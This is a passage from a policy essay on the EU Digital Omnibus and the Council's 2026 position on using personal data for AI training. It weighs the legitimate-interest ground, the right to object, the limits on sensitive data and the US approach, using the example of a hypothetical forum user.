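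Europe's data protection authorities said in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the authorities wanted a clearer balancing test, a clearer right to object and more transparency if legislators kept it. The member states at first went further, rejecting the article outright in their compromise of 15 April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the rejection as final. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still criticised the deletion. Liberties, a civil rights group, thought the Council was defending the core of the GDPR and Parliament might be more willing to cut it.

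That changed within a few months. At the end of June, Germany and seven other states asked for more time, and the Council took the vote off its agenda (AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)). Ireland, the European base of most large American AI companies, then took over the Council's presidency. A leaked Irish draft in September restored the legitimate interest ground, according to *KI* (2026) by noyb, the campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. But Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR had never made special rules for one technology.

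The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main provisions on AI:

- Companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The balancing test still applies, because it is part of that legal ground.
- Safeguards and the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground.
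- Sensitive data, such as health data, may be in a training set only incidentally and as a residue. Companies may not collect them on purpose and must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

Two days later Schrems called this "a digital expropriation of Europeans". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that processing personal data for AI would automatically be lawful, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for messages typed decades ago. It also argues that the safeguards add no protection, because the articles the text cites apply anyway.

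Some of this is overstated. The balancing test survives, so a company can still lose a case. The right to object currently covers processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. Extending it to every legal ground would broaden it, but would change nothing for a developer that relies on legitimate interest. noyb also says Germany supported the deal, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Germany wasn't defending Heron, however, since by noyb's account of the September negotiations it also wanted to restrict people's rights to information and correction.

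"Expropriation" is also an odd word for it, because it implies that people owned the data. When a state expropriates a house, it normally has to name a public purpose and pay compensation. Under the Council's text, developers have to do neither. The comparison is wrong about ownership, but it draws attention to how little the public gets in return for giving up its say.

The Council gave mainly economic reasons. Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as White reports. The foreign minister, Helen McEntee, promised it would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026)). CERRE argues more convincingly that doubt about the legal ground has held back European developers and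 that writing that ground into law would remove the doubt.

But it is unclear how much doubt the article can remove. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a German legal commentary on the Commission's version, points out that companies can already rely on legitimate interest and that everything still depends on the individual case. Developers will gain much certainty only if courts stop weighing each case with an open mind and treat the new article as a sign that training is normally acceptable. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns of this presumption. The supporters' best argument therefore works only to the extent that a more modest version of Schrems's complaint is true.

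### Where Parliament stands

None of this is law yet. Parliament still has to adopt its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply, according to Ströbele Romero, and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says there can be no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. A joint draft report in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for data subjects' rights (MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026)), so Parliament may well be the stricter side now.

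Salla and Schrems agree on a surprising amount. noyb argues that American firms would gain most from the change because most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete. Salla would also prefer European companies to use the data, and wants to include it in trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Such payments might benefit European budgets, but they would give Heron no more say than before.

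It also matters who influences the legislators. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a massive lobbying campaign by technology companies, with support from Germany and Ireland. The article presents research by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. Companies are entitled to argue for laws they want, but the case for letting legislatures decide about data assumes that the people affected can influence the outcome, and patients on a forum have no lobbying office in Brussels. According to noyb, the Commission also used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights, so legislators had less information about what people like Heron stood to lose.

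### The American position

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so a developer there usually needs no legal ground to train on personal data. California's privacy law, one of the strictest, excludes much publicly available information, which gives legal force to the argument from public availability. American regulators mostly act when a company has broken a promise. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures, after accusing it of misleading those users. In 2024 the agency warned that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

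Deleting a model is a more drastic remedy than anything Heron is likely to get by objecting in Europe. But a company that promised nothing, or put the training in its terms from the start, faces little risk under this approach. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would let people sue companies that train on their personal data without express consent.

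### What a right to object can do

The right to object resembles negative control, because a person can use it to keep a company from using her data. The Council's version seems weaker than the Commission's. Under the general rule in Article 21, a person objects on grounds relating to her "particular situation", and the company may refuse if it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. The GDPR lets people object without giving a reason only for direct marketing. The Commission would have treated AI training similarly. The Council's version refers to Article 21 instead, and noyb reads this as a right to opt out in specific cases. Heron could probably cite her illness and her job, but someone who simply doesn't want to contribute to a commercial model might have no grounds that count.

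She also has to know whom to write to and send her objection before training starts. This can work for a Facebook user whom Meta has notified. It works badly for a person whose words a developer scraped from another site, and worse for someone whom others wrote about. If a hundred developers scrape the forum, she has to send a hundred objections, the kind of task Solove says people can't manage.

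The Council's rules on cookies show that legislators could make refusing easier. According to Cornelißen's summary, websites would have to let people refuse cookies with one click and could not ask again for four months. The Commission also wanted websites to obey a signal that people set once in their browser, but the Council removed this requirement. The Council's text includes no similar signal against AI training, which would spare Heron the hundred letters if every developer had to respect it.

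Pseudonyms create a further gap. The Council would add a rule to the GDPR much like the test in the Banco Popular case. If the forum company removed Heron's email address and licensed her post, the developer could argue that the post isn't personal data when the developer holds it, and that she therefore has no right to object. Regulators should be slow to accept that argument, but Heron would depend on them to reject it.

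Even a perfect right to object would leave the developer's power almost intact. Suppose a tenth of all people objected in time and the developer honoured every request. It would still have more than 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, the model would be nearly as good, and the developer could use it on the objectors too. Honouring an objection has some value, because it protects a person's own post from leaks and memorisation and respects her wish not to take part, but it gives her no influence over what the developer builds. The developer also benefits from the default, because people who never hear about the training count as not having objected.

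Parliament should therefore restore the unconditional right, but most decisions about training shouldn't depend on it. Legislators can decide which sources are off limits and what developers must give the public in return for using the rest, and regulators can check that developers comply. The Council's limit on sensitive data is the best example in its text. A developer that scrapes a whole forum for people with multiple sclerosis can hardly say that it collected health data incidentally. If regulators enforced that limit, it would protect Heron even if she had never heard of the developer. Regulators would need to see the training set to enforce it, because automatic filters miss remarks like hers.
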